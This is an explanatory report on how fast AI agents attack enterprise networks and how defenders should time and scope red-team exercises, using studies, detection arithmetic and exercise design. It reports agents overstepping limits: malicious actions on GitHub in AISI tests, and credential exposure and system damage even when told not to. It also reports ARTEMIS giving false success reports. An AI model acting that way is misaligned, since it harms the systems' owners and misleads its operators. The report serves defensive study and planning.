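The better ARTEMIS configuration came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. According to the study's summary, some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version scored 53.2. Prices have since fallen, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run cost about $11 an hour.

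The software around a model made a large difference to its score. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and 19.4 in a simpler research agent. Two other agents refused the task, and a third got stuck in reconnaissance and found nothing.

ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It took a normal server response as proof that it had logged in with default passwords, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a web-based remote console, but ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the console and moved on. Its dependence on text helped in another case. The professionals gave up on an old server because modern browsers refused to open its management page, while both ARTEMIS configurations connected without a browser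 and exploited it.

The researchers investigated why ARTEMIS had missed some vulnerabilities by giving the GPT-5 version hints about four of them. With the hints, it found each one at least once. This suggests that its main difficulty was noticing which weaknesses were worth pursuing, because it could usually carry out the attack once it knew where to look.

The study cannot show whether defenders would have caught the agents. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched every agent session and could end it. Participants earned points for separate vulnerabilities rather than for reaching a single objective, so the study was closer to a penetration test than a red team exercise. With ten people and only a few agent runs, the exact ranking could easily change if the study were repeated.

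### Minutes for a stage, hours for a hardened network

Whether AI agents attack in minutes depends on what is timed and how well protected the network is. A series of tests on one practice network shows how fast agents can be under favorable conditions.

Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a free lab of five Windows servers with planted weaknesses. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes an early test there that gave each set of models six runs of up to two hours. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared five agent systems on the lab. The best system took over one server with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and two with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues' own system, which used newer models and estimated the difficulty of each attack route before committing to it, took over four.

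By October 2026, agents could compromise the entire lab. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports that the nine models tested took between 118 and 182 minutes to compromise all three domains. Individual attack chains took between 8.6 and 18.7 minutes. This is weak evidence, because dos Santos was testing his own tool and some details of the lab in the paper don't match the public version. The agents also started with a valid account and had prepared playbooks for the types of weakness in the lab. Without the playbooks, Claude Opus 4.8 covered 54% of the attack techniques, compared with 100% with them.

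Even as rough figures, these times are useful beside Zero Energy, because dos Santos tested two of the same models.

| Model | GOAD, all three domains | Zero Energy, median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 118 minutes | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 128 minutes | Never solved |

GPT-6 Astra took about 22 times as long on the hardened network. The two models finished only ten minutes apart on GOAD, but on Zero Energy one always succeeded and the other always failed. The set-ups differed in more than security, so the factor of 22 doesn't isolate the effect of hardening. Still, an agent's results on a weak practice network are a poor guide to how it would perform against a strong one.

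Other fast results also come from weak targets, such as the Amazon decoy system that an agent attacked in under 13 minutes. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 4.6 took over two simulated networks when no defender opposed them. One network's weaknesses included default passwords and passwords reused across several services. An organisation with those weaknesses should expect a fast attack, even if it has expensive security software.

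"Minutes" therefore fairly describes a single stage, or an attack on a weak network, but a hardened network can still take an agent most of a day. An exercise plan needs to state which of these it means, because a total duration doesn't show the large differences between steps.

Suppose that an attack has 20 steps. Eighteen take five minutes each, and the agent gets stuck for seven hours on each of the other two:

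18 × 5 minutes + 2 × 7 hours = 15.5 hours

The average is about 46 minutes per step, although no step took close to 46 minutes. A SOC that always responds within half an hour would be too late to interrupt any individual one of the eighteen quick steps. It would have plenty of time to catch the agent while the agent was stuck, if the failed attempts raised alerts.

The Zero Energy times also measure how long agents took to reach the final objective, so they are not breakout times. An agent that needed 15 hours to take the research domain may have reached its second machine much earlier.

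### How agents behave differently from human testers

Speed is a poor way to recognise an AI attacker because fast automated attacks are not new. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, makes this point in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). It is more useful to look at how agents divide their effort and what they do when something fails.

#### Parallel work

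When ARTEMIS found something interesting in a scan, it immediately started a sub-agent to investigate while the main search continued. It ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.8 on average. Human testers also leave scans running in the background, but they have to examine the results themselves. One of the best professionals in the study noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, although other participants reported the same weakness.

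Defenders can detect parallel work by comparing records from several machines. One account that probes a file server, a database and a remote console in the same minute is unusual, even for an administrator. An analyst who handles each alert separately could miss the connection, particularly if the sub-agents use different accounts.

#### Many attempts

Attacks by agents are easy to repeat. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times over four days in November, and the runs total more than four days, so some of them must have overlapped. A human team would need a great many people to repeat a two-day attack twelve times in a week.

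Repetition can turn an unreliable agent into a dangerous one. Mythos Preview first solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

and in ten attempts about 97%. Attempts against a real organisation would not be independent, because they would all hit the same network. A noisy failure could lead the defenders to close the route that the next attempt needed. It could also leave the attacker with a password that made the next attempt easier. The calculation fits an attacker with many similar victims better, since a failure at one company does not warn the others.

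#### Persistence after failure

Some older agents stopped early. In the university study, Codex reported that it was finished in less than 20 minutes and another agent did so in just under two hours, while the professionals kept finding vulnerabilities throughout their allotted time. ARTEMIS lasted longer because it regularly summarised its progress, cleared the model's working memory and continued from the summary.

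The Zero Energy agents were far more persistent. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs lasted at least 42.6 hours, and when existing tools did not work, the agents made new ones. A person would have slept during that time, so two days of continuous, varied activity from one account could indicate an agent, but not reliably, because an attacker can tell an agent to stop work each evening. Persistence also creates risks for the people running a test. For example, agents in AISI's cyber tests took malicious actions on the developer platform GitHub.

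The 29-second change of route in Argentina is the best example of how quickly an agent can recover from a blocked action. It is a single case, and the timing comes only from CrowdStrike.

#### Uneven judgement

Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts by agents to find out what had gone wrong. In 42%, the agent had a reasonable plan but lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed and managed the attack badly:

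| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent lost track of information it had found, such as a password | 18% |
| It committed to one route too early | 16% |
| It searched too much, or too little, before attacking | 12% |
| It completed single stages but did not connect them | 12% |

Deng and colleagues attribute these errors to agents' inability to judge a task's difficulty while working on it. Their own system, which estimates difficulty as it works, reduced the share of such failures from 58% to 27%. ARTEMIS showed a related weakness when it reported small faults and moved on, while the best professionals were more likely to use a first success to get further into a system.

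These studies used older models, and some of their conclusions no longer hold for newer ones, so test designers should not assume that an agent will lose track of a password it has just stolen. Deng and colleagues judged that the models of early 2026 could not carry out attacks that need creative new methods, but the Zero Energy agents carried out such attacks later that year. AISI found that a model could discover a five-step route between users' systems in a cloud environment for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought that a routine review would probably have missed it.

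When an agent makes such mistakes, defenders can see some of the consequences, such as repeated searches for the same information or logins that keep failing in the same way. False reports like those ARTEMIS produced are invisible to defenders but affect whoever is directing the agent. A criminal may waste time following up a success that never happened, and a red team that uses agents has to check every finding before reporting it.

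#### Noise

Red teams use *noise* to mean activity that defenders are likely to notice. Agents seem to be noisier than careful human attackers, though there is less evidence for this than about their technical ability. Most capability tests, including The Last Ones, give an agent no reason to be quiet, so they show little about how noisy an agent would be if it were trying to hide.

*StealthBench* (2026) addresses this problem more directly. Its researchers collected incidents in which real offensive agents exposed credentials, damaged systems or created needless activity ("noise"), and found that agents made these errors even when instructed not to. They then tested eight models on 14 tasks, using three other models as judges. The judges' ratings agreed on careless handling of credentials but differed on noise, so the benchmark's noise scores deserve less confidence than its other scores.

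Irregular's results suggest that stealth is improving more slowly than attacking ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. If this pattern holds on real networks, the newest agents will get further than their predecessors but still give defenders similar chances to notice them. The pattern is based on one company's tests of two models, and the scores don't show how a SOC would have responded.

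According to dos Santos, Claude Opus 4.8 working without guardrails in a practice lab guessed passwords so often that it would have locked accounts in a real organisation. A wave of locked accounts is easy to detect because the affected employees will call the help desk. Happe and Cito advise rebuilding the lab after every run because their agent's actions are invasive and destructive.

### Which of these traits can defenders rely on?

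Defenders can search the logs they already keep for parallel activity, locked accounts and repeated failures. The main uncertainty is how often a real AI-driven attacker would produce these signs, because researchers observed most of them in tests without active defenders.

| Trait | What defenders could see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | One source or account probing several targets at once | Lin and colleagues, on a live network |
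| Long persistence | Varied activity for a day or more without a break | AISI, on an undefended range |
| Uneven judgement | Repeated searches and failed logins | Deng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, with older models |
| Noise | Locked accounts and bursts of alerts | *StealthBench*, Irregular and dos Santos, all in test environments |
| Fast recovery from a block | A new method within seconds | One case from CrowdStrike |
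| High rate of commands | Around 1,500 commands an hour | CrowdStrike only |

A detection rule that fires only above 1,500 commands an hour would be a mistake even if CrowdStrike's figure is typical, because an attacker can slow an agent down with one line of instructions.

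## Why does a faster attacker change the result of a test?

An alert helps defenders stop an attack only if they can act on it before the attacker finishes. A faster attacker leaves them less time after every alert, so defenders who would stop nearly every slow attack may stop fewer than a third of fast ones, even if their tools raise the same alerts. Engineers worked out how to calculate this effect decades ago, first for guarded buildings and then for computer networks.

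### Protection has to last longer than detection and response

Winn Schwartau, a US security consultant, proposed measuring network security in units of time. The idea comes from the 1999 book *Time Based Security*, and Schwartau repeated it in articles such as *It's About Time* (2001). Another version, in the US Defense Department's IAnewsletter (2001), uses the example of a jewellery shop. The window breaks at once, the alarm goes off within a second and the police take two minutes, so the robbers have 121 seconds to steal what they can. The shop is secure only if

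P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect and R is the time to react. D + R is the time to contain, counted from the start of the attack. If the defenders want to protect the second machine, P is the breakout time.

Schwartau thought nobody could measure P for a network, and cautiously set it to zero. D + R is then the exposure, the time an intruder has to do damage. In Schwartau's example, a system detects the attack in 10 seconds and the message reaches an administrator 2 minutes later. The administrator takes 5 minutes to get to a keyboard and another 2 to fix the problem. The exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau called these figures optimistic, and noted that the message alone can take 64 hours, from five o'clock on Friday to nine o'clock on Monday.

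*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) adds probabilities to the same inequality. If the time until harm and the time to detect both vary randomly (following exponential distributions), the chance of preventing harm is

γ ÷ (α + γ) × e^(−αm)

where α is the rate at which attacks reach the point of harm, γ is the rate of detection and m is the delay between detection and an effective response. Suppose that harm comes after 50 seconds on average and detection after 10. An instant response prevents harm 83% of the time, but a 30-second delay reduces this to 46%. Better detection can't make up the difference, because even instant detection followed by a 30-second delay gives only 55%. Halving the delay to 15 seconds, with detection no faster than before, gives 62%. The rates are invented, but the limit on what faster detection can achieve applies whenever the response takes time.

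### Which alerts come in time?

Each stage of an intrusion gives the defenders another chance to notice it. Sandia, a US government laboratory, developed a way to calculate the combined effect of these chances for nuclear sites. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, described the method, which was simple enough for a pocket calculator.

EASI divides an attack into tasks, some of which have a sensor at the start. An alarm is useful only if the time the attacker still needs is longer than the time the guards need to arrive. Each sensor therefore contributes

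(chance that every earlier sensor missed) × (chance of an alarm here) × (chance that the guards arrive in time)

and the sum over all sensors is the probability of interruption.

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an attack by a saboteur who climbs a fence, crosses open ground and breaks through two locked doors. A camera outside has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, and a sensor on each door has a 97% chance. One alarm in ten fails to reach the guards, who take four minutes to respond.

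The probability of interruption is only 35%, despite two nearly perfect sensors. When the first door sensor goes off, the saboteur needs another 3.6 minutes on average, so the guards usually arrive too late. When the second door sensor goes off, the saboteur needs only six more seconds. Raising the camera's chance of detection to 80% would increase the probability of interruption to 75%. Keeping the original camera and halving the guards' response time would increase it to 91%, because guards responding to the first door sensor would then arrive in time.

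The critical detection point is the last sensor that still leaves enough time to respond. In *Path Analysis*, a Sandia training exercise from 2011, cutting the response time from 146 to 90 seconds moves this point one task later and raises the probability of interruption from 54% to 88%. Adding two minutes of delay at the target then raises it to 99%. After that, another sensor on the inner fence makes no visible difference.

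### The same defenders against a slow and a fast attack

The same calculation works for an intrusion. In the invented example below, each alert comes at the start of a stage, and the attacker wins by finishing the last stage. The fast attacker is about 46 times as fast overall as the slow one.

| Stage | Chance of an alert | Human pace: length | Time left at alert | Fast: length | Time left at alert |
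|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First access | 30% | 24 hours | 41 hours | 12 min | 54 min |
| 2. Credential theft | 40% | 6 hours | 17 hours | 8 min | 42 min |
| 3. Lateral movement | 50% | 4 hours | 11 hours | 6 min | 34 min |
| 4. Higher privileges | 50% | 4 hours | 7 hours | 8 min | 28 min |
| 5. Copying data out | 60% | 3 hours | 3 hours | 20 min | 20 min |

Suppose that the SOC takes 45 minutes from an alert to containment. At human pace, even an alert at the start of the last stage leaves three hours, so the attacker succeeds only by avoiding detection at all five stages:

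1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 95.8%

Only an alert at stage 1 leaves more than 45 minutes to stop the fast attacker. An alert at stage 2 comes three minutes too late, and alerts at later stages leave even less time. The chance of stopping the attack is therefore 30%, the chance of an alert at stage 1.

| Attack | Response time | Alerts in time | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 45 min | All five | 95.8% |
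| Fast | 45 min | Stage 1 | 30% |
| Fast | 30 min | Stages 1 to 3 | 79% |
| Fast | 15 min | All five | 95.8% |

The SOC detects 95.8% of the attacks in every row. With a 45-minute response, the SOC gets an alert in about two thirds of the fast attacks but the data is still lost. A report that gave only the detection rate would show no difference between the first row and the second.

### Why a pass at human pace does not carry over

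The slow exercise hardly tests the SOC's response time. Any response shorter than three hours would give the same 95.8%, so a SOC that takes 15 minutes and one that takes two and a half hours would get equally good reports. Even a ten-hour response would stop 79% of the slow attacks, the same share of fast attacks that a 30-minute response stops.

A slow test can also lead the organisation to fix the wrong things. The next table shows the effect of making one improvement at a time to a 45-minute response.

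| Improvement | Human pace | Fast attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 30% |
| Chance of an alert at stage 1 rises from 30% to 60% | 97.6% | 60% |
| Chance of an alert at stage 5 rises from 60% to 90% | 99% | 30% |
| Response time falls from 45 to 15 minutes | 95.8% | 95.8% |

When an attacker moves at human pace, the most useful improvement is better detection of data leaving the network, and a quicker response adds nothing. Against a fast attacker, a quicker response becomes the most useful improvement, while better detection of data leaving the network adds nothing. Early detection also becomes much more valuable, but it is difficult because first access usually leaves less evidence than lateral movement.

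A slow exercise is still useful if its report gives the time of each alert and of the response to it. A reader can then redo the calculation with shorter attack stages and estimate which alerts would have come too late. That estimate assumes that the defenders would respond just as quickly under pressure, and only a fast exercise can check that assumption.

Defenders can also use AI to respond faster, so the arithmetic does not show that AI favours attackers overall. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported that language models cut its reconstruction of one attack from days to hours. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses that incident and finds no measured advantage for either side, partly because researchers have no common way to measure the speed of attack and defence.

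### How far can the numbers be trusted?

The example assumes that the chances of detection are independent of each other, that speed does not make an attacker noisier, that the response either stops an attack or does nothing, and that every stage takes a fixed time. All four assumptions are doubtful. This table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Human pace, 45-min response | Fast, 45 min | Fast, 30 min | Fast, 15 min |
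|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95.8% | 30% | 79% | 95.8% |
| One shared fault prevents every alert in a fifth of attacks | 79% | 30% | 71% | 79% |
| The fast attacker is noisier and escapes notice half as often at each stage | 95.8% | 65% | 97% | 99.9% |
| The first alert triggers a control that costs the attacker five minutes | 95.8% | 58% | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| Stage and response times vary by about 30% | 95.8% | 40% | 72% | 93% |

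#### Detections that fail together

Multiplying the chances that each detection will miss an attack gives the correct overall chance only if the detections fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that this is rarely true of layered defences. If two programs each failed independently once in a thousand uses, both would fail once in a million. In experiments, separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict.

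CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise had an obvious shared fault, because the agency it tested did not read its EDR alerts every day. The second row of the table assumes a fault like this in a fifth of attacks and raises the chances of an alert in the other four fifths to keep the average at each stage the same. The human-pace result falls to 79%. The fast result stays at 30% because it depends on only one stage. Dependence between stages therefore narrows the gap between the slow and fast tests, mainly because the original slow result was too high.

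Adding more detectors may not help, because if an attack is invisible to one type of detector, ten more of that type will miss it too. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes a similar limit on repeated attempts. It compares two sets of attempts with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between any two attempts. With enough attempts, one set succeeds in every case, while the other never gets past 53% because the remaining cases are impossible for it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

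#### Speed and noise

Attackers can move more slowly to avoid detection. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024) describes an intrusion model in which skilled intruders assess the risk of detection before each step and spend time reducing it, while unskilled ones press on. To move faster, a skilled attacker would have to take less of that care.

No model in the *StealthBench* tests completed the task while staying quiet in more than 54% of its runs. But the benchmark did not compare fast agents with slow ones, so it can't show how much noise speed itself causes.

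The third row of the table assumes a large effect, with the attacker half as likely to get through each stage unnoticed. Even so, a SOC with a 45-minute response stops only 65% of fast attacks, because the noise after stage 1 comes too late for it to stop the attack. To stop 95.8% again without a quicker response, the SOC would need to catch 95.8% of attacks at first access.

#### Responses that slow an attack without ending it

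Automated containment may disable one stolen account and leave the attacker with another, but the delay can still help a lot. If the first alert triggers a control that delays the attacker by five minutes, an alert at stage 2 leaves defenders 47 minutes instead of 42, which is just enough for the 45-minute response. The chance of stopping the attack rises from 30% to 58%.

A permanent five-minute hold on large outbound transfers would have the same effect, because it comes after every point where defenders could detect the attack. Five extra minutes during first access would not change the result, because the stage 1 alert already left enough time to respond and the later alerts would leave no more time than before.

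The benefit depends on how quickly the attacker recovers. A delay of 29 seconds, like the one in Argentina, would not change any result in the example.

A response can also fail even if it arrives in time. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, multiply the chance of interrupting an attacker by the chance of then defeating them. If the SOC isolated the right machines only 80% of the time, the 95.8% would fall to 77% and the 30% to 24%.

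#### Times that vary

With fixed times, a stage 2 alert always comes three minutes too late for a 45-minute response. In practice, the attacker sometimes gets stuck and the analyst is sometimes quick. In the last row of the table, each duration is therefore drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, about the default in the EASI software that Gordon and Wyss used. The stage 2 alert is then in time in 42% of cases, while the stage 1 alert, which had nine minutes to spare, comes too late in 28%. Overall, the chance of stopping the attack rises from 30% to 40%.

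Variation in how long the guards and the attacker take matters most when the margin is small. At the critical detection point in *Path Analysis*, the guards have 18 seconds to spare. Fixed times would give a probability of interruption of about 78%, but EASI gives 54% because either side may be slower or faster than average. Variation hardly changes the human-pace result in the example because the smallest margin there is more than two hours.

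These calculations still treat the length of each stage as independent of the others. Finding an administrator's password early may speed up every later stage, and meeting an unfamiliar system may slow them all down. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have criticised simple sums of task times for not accounting enough for uncertainty and complexity.

#### More than one path

EASI analyses one route at a time, but agents don't always take the same one. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four older models 100 times each against the same deliberately weak server. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48. The chance of interruption calculated for one route might therefore not apply to the same agent's next attack.

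An attacker can also try several routes at once. If the SOC had an independent 30% chance of stopping each of two simultaneous attacks, it would stop both 9% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an alert about one attack could lead the analysts to the other.

#### Damage before the end

The model counts any interruption before the last minute as a complete success. If an alert fires at the start of stage 5, a 15-minute response stops the fast attacker five minutes before the copying finishes. By then, three quarters of the data has gone if it leaves at a steady rate. Schwartau's exposure time is more useful here because it concerns how much an intruder can take before the response arrives.

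## How should an exercise be scoped against an attacker that moves in minutes?

An exercise against a fast attacker should usually start inside the network, follow a timetable set in advance, and give the defenders a deadline in minutes. It should include nights and weekends, and the defenders need permission to cut off real machines and accounts. The organisation should also run the same attack slowly, so that it can tell whether it lost because an alert was missing or because the response took too long.

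| Choice | Human-paced exercise | Fast exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reach a named system or set of data | Reach it before the defenders contain the attack |
| Starting point | Often outside the network | Usually inside, with realistic traces of a break-in |
| Attack speed | Testers decide as they go | Fixed for each stage before the test |
| Simultaneous paths | One or two | One at first, then several |
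| Tolerance for noise | Low, because testers try to avoid alerts | Higher, and the attack continues after an alert |
| Hours | Mostly working hours | Working hours, nights and weekends |
| What defenders are told | Nothing until the end | That tests happen and what they may shut off, but not when |
| Length | Weeks to months | An hour or two per run, spread over several weeks |
| Number of runs | One | Several fast runs and at least one slow run |

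### An objective with a deadline

SpecterOps' *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026) recommends a single primary objective, because a team with two or three has to choose between them during the attack. The objective should name an asset or an outcome. Obtaining an administrator's password is a weak objective, since an attacker may reach confidential data without it.

A fast exercise also needs a deadline. For example, "Can an attacker reach our customer records?" could become "If an attacker takes control of one laptop, can we contain them within 72 minutes, before they start copying out customer records?" The second question tests containment as well as detection. In a similar example from SpecterOps, testers copy a large volume of data out of a sensitive system and the organisation measures whether its defenders could respond effectively.

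Before choosing an objective, the organisation should ask what it would change if the red team achieved it. After an exercise that simulates a fast attack, it would probably let software isolate laptops without approval or pay for better cover at night. If management has already ruled out both, the exercise will probably confirm that the response is slow without leading to a faster one.

### Starting inside the network

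Phishing can take weeks to produce one compromised laptop. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) argues that this work can use up much of an exercise without showing what happens after the attacker gets in, so the company starts from an assumed breach. Secureworks' *Adversary Simulation Exercise* offers a two-week version that begins with a compromised machine or stolen remote-access credentials. In a fast exercise, starting this way lets the testers spend their time on the minutes when a quick response can still change the result.

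But the start has to leave evidence. If the control team hands the testers a working laptop, the defenders lose any alert the break-in would have caused, which would have given them the most time to respond. In the earlier five-stage example, a SOC with a 45-minute response stopped 30% of fast attacks, all through alerts at first access. With a silent start, it would stop none, and a SOC with a 30-minute response would stop 70% instead of 79%.

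*How the Red Team Operates*, from the software company GitLab, describes a better method. A trusted insider gives the testers access, and the testers leave the traces a real breach would. The clock can then start when the testers' program first runs or the stolen account first logs in.

Starting an exercise from an assumed breach can also hide a defender's strengths. In August 2026, CISA published the results of two simultaneous exercises, one at a water utility and one at a government services organisation. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), the utility's SOC isolated the first compromised machines within minutes, and the red team had to continue from an assumed breach. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, puts the utility's containment times at 2 to 20 minutes. If CISA had started inside the network, it would have missed this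 fast containment.

Testers who get stuck may need this kind of help, which the European Central Bank (ECB) calls a leg-up in TIBER-EU, its framework for attack tests on financial firms. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the plan to list possible leg-ups and the deadlines for providing them. mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* advises giving the smallest leg-up possible. In a timed exercise, a leg-up given after containment should start a new run, because the defenders have already won the previous one.

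### Setting the speed of each stage

The ECB's test plan divides the schedule into getting in, moving through the network and getting out, and allows the dates to change. A fast exercise needs a schedule that gives the start time of every stage in minutes.

The exercise's timings should come from threat intelligence about the attackers most likely to target the organisation. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) is a good source for smaller companies, because 84% of its 661 cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Its timings suit a slow run: attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to go after the Active Directory account system, and data theft came about 79 hours after the start. For a fast run, a planner could use CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes and the 72 minutes that the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases took to reach data theft. Combining figures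 from several companies gives a plausible timetable, though perhaps not one that any of them saw in a real attack.

The scope should also depend on the type of attacker. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, expects ransomware groups to accept an AI agent's mistakes in return for speed and volume. Fabian expects attackers with a specific target to be more hesitant, because they could lose access that was hard to get if an agent is noisy. A hospital worried about ransomware therefore has more reason to pay for fast runs than a research institute worried about spies.

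During the exercise, the testers should keep to the timetable. They should wait if they finish a stage early and record any overrun, because it gives the defenders extra time. If testers sped up or slowed down when they thought someone had noticed them, as real attackers do, the runs would be impossible to compare. The organisation can add a run without a timetable at the end.

### Running the same path slowly and quickly

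A single fast run can show that the defenders lost, but it often leaves the reason unclear. Running the same attack path at two speeds helps separate the possible causes.

| Slow run | Fast run | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | Contained in time | None found on this path |
| Contained | Alert in time, containment too late | The response is too slow |
| Contained | Alert only after the attack has ended | Logs take too long to become alerts |
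| No alert | No alert | Detection is missing |
| No alert | Contained in time | Detection relies on bursts of activity, so a patient intruder could get through |

The slow run should normally come first, because a noisy fast run could put the defenders on guard for weeks, whereas if they miss the slow run, they learn nothing that would help them later. If they catch the slow run, the fast one should start from a different but equivalent laptop, preferably on another shift. The control team should hold the debriefing after all runs are over, unless the slow run exposes an urgent danger.

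Major changes to the network should also wait until the exercise is over. SpecterOps describes an exercise in which the customer's systems changed so quickly that several attack paths became irrelevant before it ended. In a two-speed test, the effect of such a change could be mistaken for an effect of the attacker's speed.

Repeating an attack path should take much less work than designing a new one, and several fast runs make the result depend less on luck. If the runs are independent, a SOC that stops 60% of fast attacks has a 60% chance of passing a single run but only about a 22% chance of passing all three of three runs (0.6³ ≈ 0.22).

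#### Do fast tests neglect stealthy intruders?

An organisation that runs exercises only at automation speed leaves slower attacks untested. Bitdefender's *Your Last Red Team Tested the Wrong Attack* warns that defences which pass such a test may still miss an attacker who spreads the same work over weeks. For example, a tool that copies a company's whole directory of accounts in one sweep creates a spike in the logs, but an intruder who collects the same information gradually may not.

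The slow run covers part of this gap, and the last row of the table describes this failure. But three or four days is short compared with the 122-day median that Mandiant reports for espionage cases, so an organisation with good reason to fear espionage also needs a long, quiet exercise like SILENTSHIELD.

#### Is a fast test worthwhile for an organisation that fails slow ones?

A test against an attacker that moves in minutes should usually not be a full red team exercise. SpecterOps advises organisations that are still building basic monitoring to choose penetration tests or purple teaming instead. In CISA's paired exercises, for example, the government services organisation's SOC received thousands of false alerts, many of them marked as more serious than the real ones, and staff dismissed some of the red team's activity as another false alarm. The organisation already had plenty to fix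 without facing a faster attack.

This is another reason to run the slow version first. If it produces no useful alerts, the organisation can cancel the fast runs and spend the money on detection.

The organisation can still test its response separately from its detection. The control team can pass the SOC a realistic alert about a prepared laptop and time everything that follows. Such a test shows whether the night shift knows whom to call and whether that person answers, even if the organisation's own tools would have missed the attack.

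### Several paths and more noise

Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in which the attacker used AI agents to set up overlapping ways back in, including through login keys, cloud accounts and the systems that build the victim's software. Unit 42 recommends cutting off all of these routes at the same time, because an attacker who loses one can continue through the others.

An exercise should include a run with at least two attack paths, after the fast runs with one path. If the testers increased the speed and the number of paths together, they couldn't tell which one caused a failure. Time to contain ends when the defenders close the last path, so if they isolate a laptop after ten minutes but a stolen cloud account still works, the intrusion is not yet contained.

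An attacker that moves faster and tries more paths usually makes more noise. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* notes that ARTEX, the tool used against South Korean banks, generated hundreds of logged events in one attempt to run commands on a web server. It also points out that a noisy intrusion can still succeed. Testers should accept setting off the alerts that a real fast attacker would, and continue until the defenders contain the intrusion or the run ends.

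The rules of engagement still need an upper limit. For authorised outside researchers, TrustedSec suggests stating which systems allow automated testing, how many requests may run at once or how quickly they may be sent, and who can approve exceptions. A fast exercise needs the same rules and technical limits on the attacking tool. The tested company's own AI agents should keep running as usual, because the defenders have to tell the agents' activity apart from the attacker's.

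### Nights and weekends

Sophos found that attackers launched 88.10% of ransomware and carried out 78.85% of data theft outside business hours. If attacks were spread evenly through the week, about 70% would fall outside business hours anyway, because a working week of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, covers only 50 of the week's 168 hours.

Attackers show a clearer preference in their start times. Of the 321 attacks whose start time Sophos could establish, 37.1% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. local time, more than twice the share expected by chance.

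Even if attackers chose their hours at random, most attacks would come when few defenders are at work. Semperis (2025), which sells security products for account systems, surveyed organisations in ten countries and found that 78% cut SOC staffing by at least half at weekends and on holidays. The 78% includes the 6% with no SOC staff at those times.

Many testing programmes avoid these hours out of consideration for staff. Under GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, testers try not to trigger on-call incidents at weekends or on holidays. Expel, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, lets its analysts go back to bed if they confirm at 2 a.m. that an attack is a test. This saves their energy for real attacks, which sometimes arrive during a test (Hencinski, Fornes and Blanton, 2020, *6 things to do before you bring in a red team*).

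Both policies make sense for an exercise that lasts weeks. But a fast run takes only an hour or two of the night shift's time, and the control team can end it as soon as the defenders contain the attack or the deadline passes. Staff can leave the full investigation until the next working day. The control team and the owners of any critical systems must be awake throughout, because a mistake at 1 a.m. is harder to repair.

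### Including everything the response depends on

The scope should include any system or company that the defenders would need in order to stop the attack. For most organisations, that means the system that handles logins, the main cloud services and any outside security provider.

A narrower exercise could have missed the water utility's weaknesses. Its SOC isolated workstations quickly, so a test limited to workstations would probably have produced an excellent report. But the red team still took over the whole domain and read employees' email in the cloud. The utility detected unusual activity in its cloud systems only after the red team had entered them. Neither organisation in the paired exercises had applied certain access controls to accounts used by software.

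Bitdefender describes a similar result at one of its customers. Endpoint security caught the testers' malicious files, but weak login rules let the testers take over user sessions and reach a cloud service without malware.

If an outside provider watches alerts at night or has to disable accounts, the exercise must include it to measure the real response time. ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) allows a small number of the provider's staff to join the control team. One manager at the provider can give permission and keep the exercise secret while the analysts on shift respond as usual.

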